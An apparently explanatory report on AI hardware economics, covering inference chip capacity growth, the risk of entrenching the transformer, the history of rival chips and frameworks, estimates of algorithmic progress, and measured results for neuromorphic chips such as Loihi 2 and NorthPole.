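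A simplified example shows why memory matters so much here. The 70-gigabyte model leaves 71 gigabytes free on an H200, enough for one user's 128,000-token cache. A GB300 has about 288 gigabytes, so it could hold the model and five such caches, even if it did arithmetic no faster. On Epoch AI's index, a GB300 has eight times the capacity of an H200, a much larger gap than in peak operations.

Li found that, on this index, the capacity of all the AI chips sold so far grew 4.6-fold in the year to the second quarter of 2026 (90% interval 4.2 to 5.1), compared with 2.6-fold when measured in 8-bit operations. Nvidia's Blackwell chips account for most of the difference. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* attributes about 47% of all agent capacity in mid-2026 to the GB300 and the closely related B300, and another 26% to the slightly older B200 and GB200.

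This is good evidence that fitting hardware to inference is worthwhile. It also suggests that the company with the most general chip can do much of this itself by adding memory, using shorter number formats and speeding up links. At that pace, the world's agent capacity grows 8.57-fold in about 17 months, which equals the cost advantage of the hardwired design.

Epoch AI doesn't expect growth to stay so high. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much agent capacity as those sold a year earlier, a slower rate of growth than that of the whole stock. The next step, from the GB300 to Nvidia's Vera Rubin generation, should bring a 2.2-fold gain per chip instead of eightfold.

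Measured comparisons vary more than the index implies. Artificial Analysis replays the recorded work of coding agents and counts how many a system can serve at once while still answering each one quickly enough. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* gives results that Nvidia presented: 57.5 agents per GB300 and 1.4 per H200, a ratio of 41 instead of eight. The speed requirement probably explains part of this. A chip that is barely fast enough for one agent can hardly add a second, so the older chip scores very low. The most specialised chips have had less outside testing. InferenceX covers chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google and OpenAI, but not the Groq 3 or the WSE-3.

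### From faster inference to more capable AI

More inference speeds up AI only if it makes models more capable or helps people develop better ones. The simplest way to use it for this is to have models reason for longer. Since September 2024, developers have released reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer and so use far more tokens. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason this way.

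That comparison can't isolate the effect of extra inference, because developers also trained reasoning models in new ways and put most of their effort into them. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that progress accelerated in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models came out, and says only that the two roughly coincide. Progress on this scale also happened mostly on GPUs and TPUs. It shows that inference has become valuable, which is a reason to want better inference chips, but not that those chips have raised capability.

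A second route is more attempts at the same task. If an agent succeeds 10% of the time and its attempts are independent, ten attempts give it a 65% chance of at least one success:

1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 0.65

This works well when a computer can check the answer, as with a mathematical proof or a program that has to pass tests, but badly when a person has to read all ten answers to find the good one. A model also tends to repeat its mistakes, so its attempts are often not independent.

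Both routes depend more on the price of tokens than on how fast one user receives them, because ten slow attempts can run in parallel and finish as soon as one. Speed matters when each step has to wait for the previous one. In Nvidia's example, an agent writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning and code, which takes 50 seconds at 100 tokens per second and about 1.5 seconds on its Groq rack. An agent may do this hundreds of times in one task.

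But agents also wait for programs to run. If a fraction f of the time goes on writing tokens and a new chip writes them s times faster, the whole task speeds up by a factor of

1 ÷ (1 − f + f ÷ s)

Suppose an hour-long task consists of 36 minutes of writing and 24 minutes of running tests. A chip that generates 3,431 tokens per second instead of 60 makes the writing 57 times faster, but the whole task still takes nearly 25 minutes, which is only 2.4 times faster. Even an infinitely fast chip would make the task only 2.5 times faster, because the tests would still take 24 minutes.

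The same formula applies to reinforcement learning, which developers now use heavily to train reasoning models. The model tries to solve a problem many times, a program scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. Producing those attempts is inference, so a better inference chip speeds up training directly. If inference takes 80% of the training time and becomes ten times faster, training runs 3.6 times faster. Speed per user also matters, since training may have to wait for the longest attempt to finish. An attempt of 100,000 tokens takes over half an hour at 50 tokens per second and about half a minute at 3,400.

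This may be the strongest part of the case for chips like Groq's and Cerebras's, which can load new weights after each adjustment. A chip with the model built in can't, so it could produce these attempts only in the first round.

The last route is AI research itself. Researchers already use coding agents to write and run experiments. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* report that OpenAI researchers' use of these agents, valued at the prices outside customers pay, has recently doubled about every month. No chip could keep up with that for long, since a year of monthly doubling would mean a 4,096-fold increase, but the growth suggests that researchers find the agents useful enough to want many more tokens. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that worldwide demand for tokens was growing roughly tenfold a year, while the capacity to supply them was growing 3.4-fold, though it called these estimates highly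 uncertain.

Faster agents would still leave researchers waiting for experiments. If an agent writes the code for a week-long training run in a minute instead of an hour, the run itself still takes a week. Research should therefore speed up most where experiments are short and a program can judge the result. Where progress depends on large training runs, inference chips help mainly with the reinforcement learning part of those runs.

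### The risk of entrenching the transformer

A chip that gains speed by fitting one type of model makes other types relatively more expensive. damnang2 describes this as a tension between flexibility and efficiency. Suppose a specialised chip can generate text from a transformer at an eighth of the cost, and a new type of model runs only on GPUs. The new model would have to do the same work with an eighth of the computation to match the transformer's price. This extends Hooker's argument from testing models to running them.

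How much a chip limits the choice of models depends on what is fixed in its hardware. A TPU can run any network made of large matrix multiplications. Groq's and Cerebras's chips are also programmable, and their fast memory might suit some models that GPUs run poorly. Sohu, a chip from the start-up Etched, is more specialized. Liu and colleagues say it builds the transformer's flow of data into the hardware. Their own design fixes every weight, so it could not run even a better transformer.

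Memory limits have already influenced the design of language models. In the original transformer, attention has many parallel parts, called heads, and each keeps its own section of the cache. Later models let several heads share a section, and some now store a compressed version instead. Patel and Singh describe these changes as driven by hardware, because each one made the cache smaller but the design more complex. They calculate that GPT-3, which used the original method, would need a 618-gigabyte cache for 128,000 tokens, while the newer Llama 3 70B needs 42.9 gigabytes.

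Chips with much faster memory would reduce that pressure, but designers would then have to keep models small enough to fit in on-chip memory or divide them neatly between two kinds of chip. Researchers could still use GPUs to show that a new design works, since inference chips don't replace the machines they use for training. Deploying it would be harder, because a company would have to decide whether the new model was good enough to justify leaving its fastest and cheapest chips idle.

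## How rivalry between chips compares with rivalry between software ideas

Since 2012, AI developers have replaced recurrent networks with transformers in language models, turned many transformers into mixtures of experts and changed their main programming tools more than once, while the GPU has stayed their main chip. Software improved more than chips did, but that doesn't establish that competition between software ideas mattered far more than competition between chips. Software ideas were far cheaper to try, and many of the software gains appeared only because computing budgets were growing at the same time.

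### Rival chips since the 1980s

By the late 1980s, specialised hardware for neural networks was no longer a novelty, according to Hooker. The best-known parallel computer of the time was the 1985 Connection Machine, made by the American company Thinking Machines. Hooker groups it with Japan's fifth-generation computer project and other machines that were designed for programs made of logical rules and were poorly suited to neural networks. Thinking Machines went bankrupt after it lost its funding from DARPA, the American military's research agency.

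Hooker seems mistaken in putting the Ring Array Processor of 1989 in the same group. Its builders, at a research institute in Berkeley, presented it as a machine for "connectionist applications", meaning neural networks. A poor match with neural networks therefore can't be the whole reason these machines fell out of use.

Money explains more of why early neural-network chips did not catch on. Hooker writes that an analogue chip from 1991 and a later design called HipNet-1 both looked promising, but every improvement meant paying for custom silicon again. No consumer product used such chips, so there were too few buyers to share the cost, and the machines had no common software.

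General-purpose processors were also improving so fast that a specialised chip soon lost its lead. To stay ahead, a small company had to release new versions as often as the large processor makers did, without their sales revenue to pay for development.

GPUs are the clearest case of a different chip changing the course of AI, though they were designed for graphics and already had a mass market among gamers. From about 2004, a few researchers used them for neural networks. In 2012, Google researchers needed 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later, another group did the same job with four GPUs and two CPU cores, by Hooker's count. Backpropagation was about four decades old by the time GPUs made it practical for deep networks.

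Google designed its TPU for neural networks. The first version, which Google began using in its data centres in 2015, could only run trained models, not train them. Google reported in 2017 that it was 15 to 30 times faster at this than a server CPU and a GPU of the same period, with 30 to 80 times the performance per watt. That GPU had no dedicated circuits for matrix multiplication. Nvidia began adding them to its GPUs the same year, which narrowed the gap.

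Start-ups had a harder time, and none displaced the GPU. Intel bought Nervana in 2016 and Habana in 2019, then dropped Nervana's chips in favour of Habana's. Wave Computing went bankrupt in 2020, and Japan's SoftBank bought Britain's Graphcore in 2024. Groq licensed its technology to Nvidia and its founder joined the company, while Cerebras found large customers for fast inference. But rivals have changed what Nvidia, the leading company, offers. It now sells matrix circuits like the TPU's and a chip based on Groq's.

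### How software converged

Neural-network researchers had poor software as well as poor chips. According to Hooker, most of them wrote in low-level languages such as C++ because LISP and Prolog were so awkward for neural networks. Better tools came slowly. A neural-network toolbox for Matlab appeared in 1992, and the Lush and Torch libraries followed in 2002.

After that, new frameworks arrived every few years. Theano, from the University of Montreal, automatically computed the derivatives needed for training and compiled the program for a GPU. Caffe, from Berkeley, let people define an image network in a short text file. Google released TensorFlow in 2015, Facebook followed with PyTorch about a year later, and Google added JAX in 2018.

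Theano and early TensorFlow required programmers to describe a whole calculation before running any of it. PyTorch ran each line as the program reached it, which made mistakes easier to find, and many researchers switched to it. TensorFlow made this style its default in 2019. By then Theano's developers had stopped major work, and Caffe's successor had merged into PyTorch. Most researchers now use PyTorch or JAX, so the choice of framework is about as narrow as the choice of chip supplier.

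Model designs narrowed too. Convolutional networks, which detect the same small patterns all over an image, led image recognition after 2012. LSTM (long short-term memory) networks, which are recurrent networks with gates that control what they keep and forget, led in language. The transformer, introduced in 2017, overtook the LSTM within a few years and then spread to images. Mixture-of-experts models and hybrids with state-space layers mostly change parts of the transformer. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an opinion newsletter, observes that GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 don't look very different as algorithms, although they were released almost six years apart.

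Researchers tried many alternatives before software converged. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) covers more than 400 language models from about 200 papers, all tested on the same three collections of text. Of the 230 models used to measure the transformer's contribution, 127 were not transformers. No similar contest between chips has taken place. Most rival chips never ran the leading models of their day at full scale.

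### The price of a trial

According to figures Hooker cited in 2020, a new chip typically cost $30 million to $80 million and took two to three years to develop. An ambitious design can now cost much more. Liu and colleagues estimated $184 million for their hardwired language model, though this is an unusual case and covers a set of 16 chips.

Testing a software idea can be quick and cost almost nothing. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, compared model designs by training small networks with 1.6 million to 29 million weights. According to Epoch AI's newsletter, their largest runs used about 10¹⁸ operations. An H100 can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second, so even at a tenth of that speed it would finish such a run in under three hours. A researcher whose idea fails can then change the code and try again, while a chip designer who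 finds a serious mistake after manufacture may need new masks and have to wait months.

Testing a software idea at the full scale of a frontier model can cost more than developing a chip. Hooker cites an estimate of more than $12 million for training GPT-3. The largest training runs have now probably passed 10²⁶ operations, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). On H100s running at 40% of their top speed, that many operations would take about 69 million chip-hours and cost nearly $140 million at $2 an hour.

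Developers avoid this by testing ideas on small models and extrapolating, which sometimes misleads them. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who worked on GPT-4.5, as saying that many changes "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". It is harder to detect ideas that do badly at small scale but would work at large scale, because nobody pays for a large test of an idea that failed a small one.

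Tests on small models can mislead even influential research. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised developers to use extra computation mainly for larger models and much less for more text. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that model size and text should grow in equal proportion, a rule named after their model, Chinchilla. Gundlach and colleagues note that later researchers traced the earlier mistake partly to the small size of the models Kaplan's team had tested.

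Software ideas are also easier to copy. Anyone can read the transformer paper and write a small transformer in a few hundred lines of code, while chip companies guard their designs because a leak can threaten the firm's survival. But published papers don't contain everything. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds up to 61-fold differences in the computation developers need to reach the same capability. It concludes that part of the gain from better algorithms stays private, and that techniques may spread more slowly than people often assume.

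Adoption is faster for software too. In the dataset of Ho and colleagues, a transformer of the kind that later became GPT appears only a year after the original transformer paper, and GPT-2 appears a year after that. GPUs were already on sale when researchers first tried them for neural networks, but it took about eight years from those experiments to AlexNet's victory in 2012.

Losing chips are also harder to revive than losing software ideas. When a chip company fails, production stops, its engineers disperse and nobody can buy the machine to try something new on it. A losing software idea is still available in its paper. For example, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy took an image network from 1989, kept it the same size and cut its error rate by 60% using modern training methods. Recurrent networks lost to the transformer, but some of their methods returned in state-space models such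 as Mamba.

Software ideas take little effort to test, partly because researchers everywhere have similar GPUs and can run one another's code. If ten incompatible chips shared the market equally, researchers would often have to adapt a program before they could test a new idea. The use of similar chips may therefore account for some of the variety in software.

### Measuring what software has added

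In some older fields, researchers have compared software and hardware directly. Ho and colleagues describe an experiment in which programs from 2019 for solving large logic puzzles ran on computers from 1999, and programs from the early 2000s ran on computers from 2019. The two combinations solved a similar number of puzzles, so about 20 years of better software had helped roughly as much as 20 years of better hardware.

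Nobody can do this as neatly for language models, because nobody in 2014 trained one with the computation of 2023. Ho and colleagues used statistics instead. They started from a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's error:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the error in predicting the next token, N is the number of weights, and D is the amount of training text. E is the error that would remain however large the model was, and the other symbols are constants fitted to data. Ho and colleagues then let the effective values of N and D grow by a fixed percentage each year, which treats better algorithms as equivalent to a larger model and more training text.

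Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of weights and D is the amount of text, so gains in the two multiply. If better algorithms made each model perform as though it had 1.2 times as many weights and 2.2 times as much text, the effect would be the same as 2.6 times as much computation. Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of the formula they fitted and chose one that was nearly the best at predicting results for models left out of the fit.

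Ho and colleagues found that the computation needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), a 2.7-fold improvement each year. Their published conference paper gives a wider interval of 2 to 22 months, or between 1.5-fold and 64-fold a year.

Extending the trend across 2014 to 2023 gives a gain from better algorithms equivalent to about a 22,000-fold increase in computation. Physical computation grew about a millionfold in that period, so it contributed more. Ho and colleagues warned that they had not directly observed an algorithmic gain even half that large in their data, and that some improvements might work only in large models.

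### Newer and higher estimates

The 2024 study measured how well models predict text. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured what models can do, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They placed models and benchmarks on a single scale, so that a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. They then related capability to training computation:

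C = k ln F + b

C is capability, F is the number of operations used in training, k measures how much extra computation helps, and b is the quality of the algorithms. The estimate of k, 0.168, is an average across three families of Meta's Llama models, chosen because the models in a family differ in size but share the same methods. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. To get the same rise from computation alone, a developer would need exp(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six, times as much computation.

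Training computation grows fivefold a year, which adds 0.168 × ln 5, or 0.27, to capability. Adding the 0.30 from software gives 0.57, close to the 0.55 a year that the study measured for the best models. Only about 0.06 of the 0.27 comes from chips that do more per dollar, and the rest comes from higher spending. By this rough estimate, better software has contributed about five times as much as cheaper computation.

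But the estimate of k is very uncertain. One Llama family implies a fourfold software gain per year, and another implies a 20-fold gain. The method also assumes that better software saves the same proportion of computation at every scale, because there was too little data to test this.

In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimated how quickly the computation needed to reproduce an existing capability falls. For each level of capability, Scher drew a line through the models that had each reached it with less computation than any before. The estimated yearly reduction ranged from about twofold to 30,000-fold across levels, with a median of 16-fold and a weighted average of 57-fold.

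One reader objected that the result depended on Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, which are known for using a lot of computation. The reader withdrew the objection after Scher removed both models, which lowered the average to 44-fold but left the median at 16-fold. Other problems remain. Newer models may be better tuned to the benchmarks, and many reason at length before answering, so they save computation in training but use more when they are run.

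Catching up is also easier than leading, because a developer can train a small model on the output of a larger one, a method called distillation. Epoch AI's newsletter gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of BERT's abilities with 3% as much training computation. That 3% doesn't include the computation used to train BERT itself.

| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly fall in training computation | Range |
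|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Predicting text, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Frontier models on many benchmarks | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| Scher | Catching up with existing models, 2023–2025 | 16-fold or 57-fold; 20-fold expected for the next year | 2 to 200 |
| Epoch AI | A personal best guess that includes training after the main run | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |

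The last estimate, tenfold a year, would compound to a millionfold gain over the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. The newsletter's author finds that hard to explain by differences between two such similar designs, and thinks much of the gain came from better data. Developers now filter their text carefully, generate some of it with other models and spend billions of dollars on data. If that is right, much of what these studies count as algorithmic progress had little to do with rival model designs.

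*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* gives a lower figure, a 7.5-fold gain from shared algorithmic improvements while frontier computation grew almost 5,000-fold. It also finds that better techniques mattered most for models below the frontier.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

Gundlach and colleagues looked for the individual ideas behind the 22,000-fold estimate. They took a small modern transformer and replaced one component at a time with an older version, then measured how much more computation the model needed to reach the same performance. Most of the improvements saved less than half the computation. Multiplying the separate savings, including the change from LSTM to transformer, gives 21.7-fold, but all the changes together saved only 7.9-fold, so even software gains don't simply multiply.

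The missing gains appeared when the researchers compared models of different sizes. To reach a modest level of performance, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer. To reach a better level, which takes larger models, it needed 29 times as much. If the curves are extended to about 10²² operations, the trend for notable models in 2023, an early transformer has a 352-fold advantage. The Chinchilla rule multiplies this gain by 3.7 at that scale, and improvements that work equally well at every scale multiply it by only 2.6. The combined gain is about 3,360-fold, and the transformer and the Chinchilla rule account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale.

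Such gains can't be divided neatly between software and hardware, as an invented example shows. Suppose a new design gives a fivefold saving in compute on a training run of 10¹⁶ operations, and the saving grows 2.5-fold with each tenfold increase in the run's size. At 10²² operations, the saving is about 1,200-fold.

Adopting the new design on the small budget gives a developer a fivefold gain, while using a million times as much computation with the old design gives a millionfold gain. If the two gains were independent, doing both would give a five-millionfold gain, but the actual gain is 1.2-billionfold. The extra factor of 244 requires both the new design and the extra computation. Studies that credit this factor to algorithms make software look powerful, and crediting it to computation would do the same for chips and budgets.

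*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts this criticism of the usual formula, which multiplies computation by algorithmic quality. It describes an extreme alternative in which better algorithms help only until their quality matches the available computation. With 100 units of computation, raising quality from 10 to 100 would make a model ten times as capable, but raising it further would have no effect until the developer had more computation.

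Software progress looks slow to someone with a small fixed budget. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10¹⁶ operations, algorithms improved perhaps 20-fold in about a decade, while Moore's law would have given a 32-fold improvement in ten years. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) puts scale-independent software gains at only about 9% a year. Hardware price-performance has grown several times faster.

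Measured efficiency growth also depends on the baseline. Suppose a developer trains a mixture-of-experts transformer with more computation every year. Compared with an LSTM, its efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year. Compared with an ordinary transformer, it stays about twice as efficient. Both figures are correct, but only the second describes what a developer who already uses transformers would gain.

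These results rest on a long extrapolation. The LSTM experiments stopped below 10¹⁷ operations, and the researchers extended their curves to the 2023 level, which is about 100,000 times higher. The total is also sensitive to small changes in the curves. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* quotes a 6,930-fold total from Gundlach and colleagues, about twice the 3,360-fold total in their revised paper. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better settings might have improved the LSTM's results, since few researchers have studied how to scale it. They also didn't test improvements in data or in training after the main run.

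Epoch AI's newsletter adds that models have recently kept improving without much growth in training computation, and that better data explains this more easily than designs that need scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* raises another possibility, that researchers have found mostly ideas that work at large scale because their employers kept buying more computation. If budgets stopped growing, they might look for ideas that help smaller models.

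### Whether software variety has mattered more

On the usual accounting, software has clearly contributed more to frontier models than better hardware price-performance has, but this doesn't show that variety in software has contributed more than variety in chips. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 72% of the gain they could explain, on a logarithmic scale, to the change from LSTMs to transformers. Hundreds of other designs added little directly, but they mattered because nobody knew beforehand which design would succeed, and trying many made researchers more likely to find it.

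The same reasoning applies to chips. Most rivals to the CPU contributed nothing lasting to AI, but one of them, the GPU, made deep networks practical. It also provided enough computation for the transformer's advantage to appear. With only the computation available to researchers in the 1990s, the transformer might have looked little or no better than the LSTM. Ho and colleagues cite evidence that older designs can be more efficient than transformers at small scales.

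The experiments are also fairly good evidence that the transformer would have beaten the LSTM on a chip that suited both equally well. Gundlach and colleagues count operations, so the time a GPU wastes on an LSTM doesn't affect their result. The transformer still won, by a margin that grew with scale. This counts against the suspicion, which Hooker's idea might raise, that it won only because it suited GPUs better. The experiments provide no evidence about designs that nobody developed because they ran too slowly on GPUs.

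We can't tell from the historical record how much a wider variety of chips would have contributed, because so few were properly tried. Since 2012, researchers have tried hundreds of software ideas, one of which was the transformer, but only a few kinds of chip have been used to train large models. The measured contribution of rival chips may be small because they had little to offer, or because developers couldn't afford to test them.

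The GPU's history suggests that cost mattered a great deal. Researchers could test GPUs on neural networks by buying a graphics card and writing some code, which cost them little more than trying a new algorithm. Backers of the machines of the 1980s and 1990s had to pay for the chip, the software and the factory run before anyone knew whether the idea worked.

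## What neuromorphic chips have achieved in tests

Researchers have tested neuromorphic chips on smaller tasks for more than a decade, but nobody has tried them at the scale of a leading AI model. Reported energy savings range from twofold to 176,000-fold, mostly because studies differ in the task, the chip used for comparison, and whether researchers measured the energy on a chip or calculated it.

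### TrueNorth, Loihi and Loihi 2

In 2014, IBM presented TrueNorth, a chip with a million spiking neurons, in *Science*. In its main demonstration, the chip found people, bicycles and vehicles in street video while drawing 63 milliwatts. An ordinary processor simulating the same spiking networks used 176,000 times as much energy per event. That ratio is a poor guide to the saving in practice, because nobody would look for cars in a video by simulating spikes on an ordinary processor. A more useful result came in 2016, when IBM adapted conventional image networks to TrueNorth. The chip classified 1,200 to 2,600 small images per second using 25 to 275 milliwatts, with accuracy close to the best at the time.

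Applied Brain Research, a Canadian company, tested Intel's first Loihi chip in 2018 on keyword spotting, in which a device listens for a set phrase. Loihi used 0.27 millijoules per decision, compared with 1.5 for Intel's Movidius (a small conventional accelerator), 5.6 for an Nvidia Jetson board and 29.8 for a desktop GPU. These measurements exclude the energy each chip draws when idle, and every chip handled one recording at a time.

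In 2021 Intel researchers surveyed three years of Loihi results and found that ordinary feed-forward networks, in which signals pass straight from input to output, gained little or nothing from the chip. The large gains, sometimes a factor of 1,000 or more, came from networks with feedback loops, sparse activity or precisely timed spikes.

In 2025, Intel researchers and colleagues removed most of the connections from a small recurrent network that processes sound, and ran it on the neuromorphic chip Loihi 2. The pruned network used 149 times less energy than the full network on a Jetson, Nvidia's small GPU computer, and responded 42 times faster. Some of the energy saving came from the pruning rather than the chip. The comparison is still partly fair, because a GPU can't gain much from connections removed in an irregular pattern.

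### The large machines

Intel built Hala Point, its largest neuromorphic system, for Sandia National Laboratories in 2024. It contains 1,152 Loihi 2 chips with 1.15 billion neurons and draws at most 2,600 watts. Intel reported more than 15 trillion 8-bit operations per second per watt, against a peak of about 2.8 trillion for an H100. The test network processed random noise and performed no useful task. 90% of its connections had been removed and only about a tenth of its neurons were active at a time, so the result shows how fast the machine can run a very sparse network.

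SpiNNaker 2, developed in Dresden and Manchester, has 152 small programmable processors on each chip instead of fixed neuron circuits. Its designers planned a machine in Dresden with about 35,000 of these chips. The published language test, described in *Language Modeling on a SpiNNaker 2 Neuromorphic Chip* (2023), used a recurrent model small enough to fit on one chip. The model's units send a signal only when their value crosses a threshold. The chip used less energy than an Nvidia GPU when processing one request at a time.

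### NorthPole

IBM presented NorthPole, its successor to TrueNorth, in *Science* in 2023. Unlike TrueNorth, it uses ordinary low-precision arithmetic instead of spikes. It spreads 224 megabytes of memory among and around its 256 cores, so it never fetches weights from a separate memory chip. This makes it a near-memory chip, closer to Groq's design than to Loihi's. On a standard image-recognition network, it processed 25 times as many images per joule as an Nvidia GPU made with a similar manufacturing process. Matching the process is a good way to isolate the effect of the design, but the GPU dated from 2017, and a buyer in 2023 could have had a newer one.

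In 2024 IBM ran a language model with 3 billion weights on 16 NorthPole cards in one server. Each token took less than a millisecond, and the server produced 28,356 tokens per second. IBM reported that this was 46.9 times faster than the most energy-efficient GPU it compared, and 72.7 times more energy-efficient than the fastest GPU. The two ratios may refer to different GPUs.

A later system used 288 cards and 30 kilowatts to run three copies of a model with 8 billion weights, with 28 users at once and 2.8 milliseconds per token. If each copy served 28 users, the system produced about 30,000 tokens per second at 1 joule each. These are the strongest language results in this group of chips because they were measured on models that people can use. But each user's text was limited to 2,048 tokens, and a coding agent may need more than 100 times that.

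### A language model on Loihi 2

*Scalable MatMul-free Language Modeling* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents a language model that works without matrix multiplication. Every weight in its large matrices is 1, −1 or 0, so the chip adds, subtracts or skips each input. Like Mamba, the model keeps a fixed-size state instead of a key-value cache. Both features suit Loihi 2.

The Loihi version has 370 million weights in 24 blocks, one per chip. Published figures for its performance differ widely. The table gives these figures for 500-token texts, along with results for conventional chips.

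| System and model | Tokens per second | Millijoules per token | Source of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 Loihi 2 chips, 370 million weights | 41.5 | 405 | Measured on all 24 chips |
| Loihi 2, same model | 59.4 | 70.8 | Calculated from one chip |
| Loihi 2, same model with sparser activity | 224 | 75 | Projected |
| Jetson Orin Nano, transformer with 400 million weights | 14.3 | 723 | Measured |
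| Jetson Orin Nano, Qwen2 with 500 million weights | 13.4 | 791 | Measured |
| H100, the Loihi model | 13.4 | 10,100 | Measured |

The widely repeated claim of ten times less energy and four times the speed of a small GPU comes from the second row. Zhu and colleagues measured one block on one chip and estimated that the full model would produce 71.3 tokens per second at 59 millijoules each. After allowing for a 20% slowdown from communication between chips, they estimated 59.4 tokens per second at 70.8 millijoules each. *Spike-driven Large Language Model* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) repeats the tenfold and fourfold figures.

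The first row is better evidence because Abreu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*, ran all 24 blocks and measured the power directly. Their system ran at about three times the Jetson's speed and used a little over half its energy per token. Zhu and colleagues write that energy per token stayed stable as they added chips, which is hard to reconcile with a rise from 59 to 405 millijoules. Abreu and colleagues expect further tuning to bring the 24-chip figure closer to the estimate, but the newest work from overlapping authors still uses 405 millijoules as its measured baseline. Until someone measures a lower figure, the gains to cite are about threefold in speed and twofold in energy efficiency.

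Even those results make Loihi look somewhat better than it is. The Loihi model averaged 39.6% on six multiple-choice tests where guessing would score about 33%, while Qwen2 averaged 51.1%. The hardware tests also left out the layers that turn words into numbers and back, which would need about seven more chips.

The conventional chips weren't running well either. Qwen2 at 16 bits per weight takes up about 1 gigabyte, and the Jetson can read at least 68 gigabytes per second, so its memory speed would allow 68 tokens per second instead of 13.4. The H100 was even further below its limit. Its memory is fast enough to read the small model thousands of times per second, so its 13.4 tokens per second probably reflect software delays. A 25-fold energy saving over an H100 running that slowly is not very impressive.

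Richter, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Driven Language Models with Sparse Neural Activity for Neuromorphic Hardware*, trained the model to set small signals to zero, so that the chip could skip the work they would cause. This removed 80% of the operations on the chip and lowered the average score on their tests from 41.9% to 39.7%. They then multiplied the measured speed by the expected savings:

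41.5 × 1/0.20 × 1/(0.8 + 0.2 × 0.67) ≈ 224 tokens per second

The first factor accounts for operations the chips skip, and the second for signals they no longer send one another. The sparser model has not run on Loihi, so the result depends on the chip skipping as much work as the formula assumes.

The Loihi paper's headline result is that the chip ran 37 times as fast as a Jetson and used one-sixteenth of the energy. That result is for reading a 500-token prompt, which the Jetson does inefficiently. For an 8,000-token prompt, the paper's own table implies that Loihi was only six times as fast and used a quarter of the energy. The paper also calls the Loihi model "billion-parameter". The researchers did train a version with 2.7 billion parameters, but the Loihi figures are for one with 370 million.

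Larger models would need far more chips. If 370 million weights take 31 chips, all 1,152 chips in Hala Point would hold about 14 billion weights, which is small for a current model.

### Larger spiking language models

The Chinese Academy of Sciences released SpikingBrain in 2025 in versions with 7 billion and 76 billion weights. It ran on GPUs, and its developers trained it on several hundred C550 chips from the Chinese company MetaX, starting from an existing Qwen model. They report that it starts to answer an input of four million tokens more than 100 times sooner than a standard transformer. That gain comes from forms of attention that need less computation and does not depend on spikes.

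SpikingBrain's developers calculated the energy saving from its spikes rather than measuring it. They used the share of possible spikes that don't occur, about 69%, and standard figures for the energy of one addition or multiplication. The result was a saving of 97.7% (43-fold) over 16-bit arithmetic and 85.2% (sevenfold) over 8-bit arithmetic. The 8-bit comparison is the relevant one because inference on GPUs already widely uses 8-bit and 4-bit numbers. Neither figure includes the energy for moving weights, which is often larger than the energy for arithmetic.

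Xu and colleagues converted existing Llama and Qwen models with 7 billion to 14 billion weights into spike-driven models. Their method rounds each signal to a small whole number and spreads that number over several time steps as spikes. Allowing negative spikes halves the number of steps, and cutting off weak signals makes most of these numbers zero. They claim seven times less energy use than earlier spiking language models, up to 13 times less than an ordinary 4-bit version, and accuracy on a par with the best 4-bit models. They don't list a run on a neuromorphic chip among their contributions, and they offer the model as inspiration for designing future chips. The energy figures are therefore best read as estimates of what a suitable chip could save.

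Wu, Ruah and colleagues (2026), in *Neuromorphic Diffusion Language Models*, combine spikes with diffusion, another way of generating text. A diffusion language model starts with a block of blanks and fills them in over several rounds, so it can read its weights once for several tokens. Their model has about 250 million weights and translates German into English. They simulated it on an Nvidia GPU, counted the spikes and calculated speed and energy from assumed hardware values. They assumed, for example, that reading a bit from on-chip memory takes a twentieth of the energy of reading it from a separate memory chip. Much of any energy saving they find for on-chip memory therefore follows from this assumption.

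### Why the gains can vanish in a data centre

Almost all of these comparisons give the GPU one request at a time, which is how it wastes most energy. Olin-Ammentorp uses a simple formula for the energy per token when b requests share a batch:

E(b) = (mb + k) / b

Here m is the energy that each request adds, and k is the energy that the whole batch shares, mainly for reading the weights. For example, if m is 0.1 joules and k is 10 joules, a GPU uses 10.1 joules per token with one request but only 0.2 with 100. A chip that cuts k tenfold but can't batch requests always uses 1.1 joules per token. That is about a ninth of the GPU's energy when the GPU handles one request, the same when it handles 10, and over five times as much when it handles 100.

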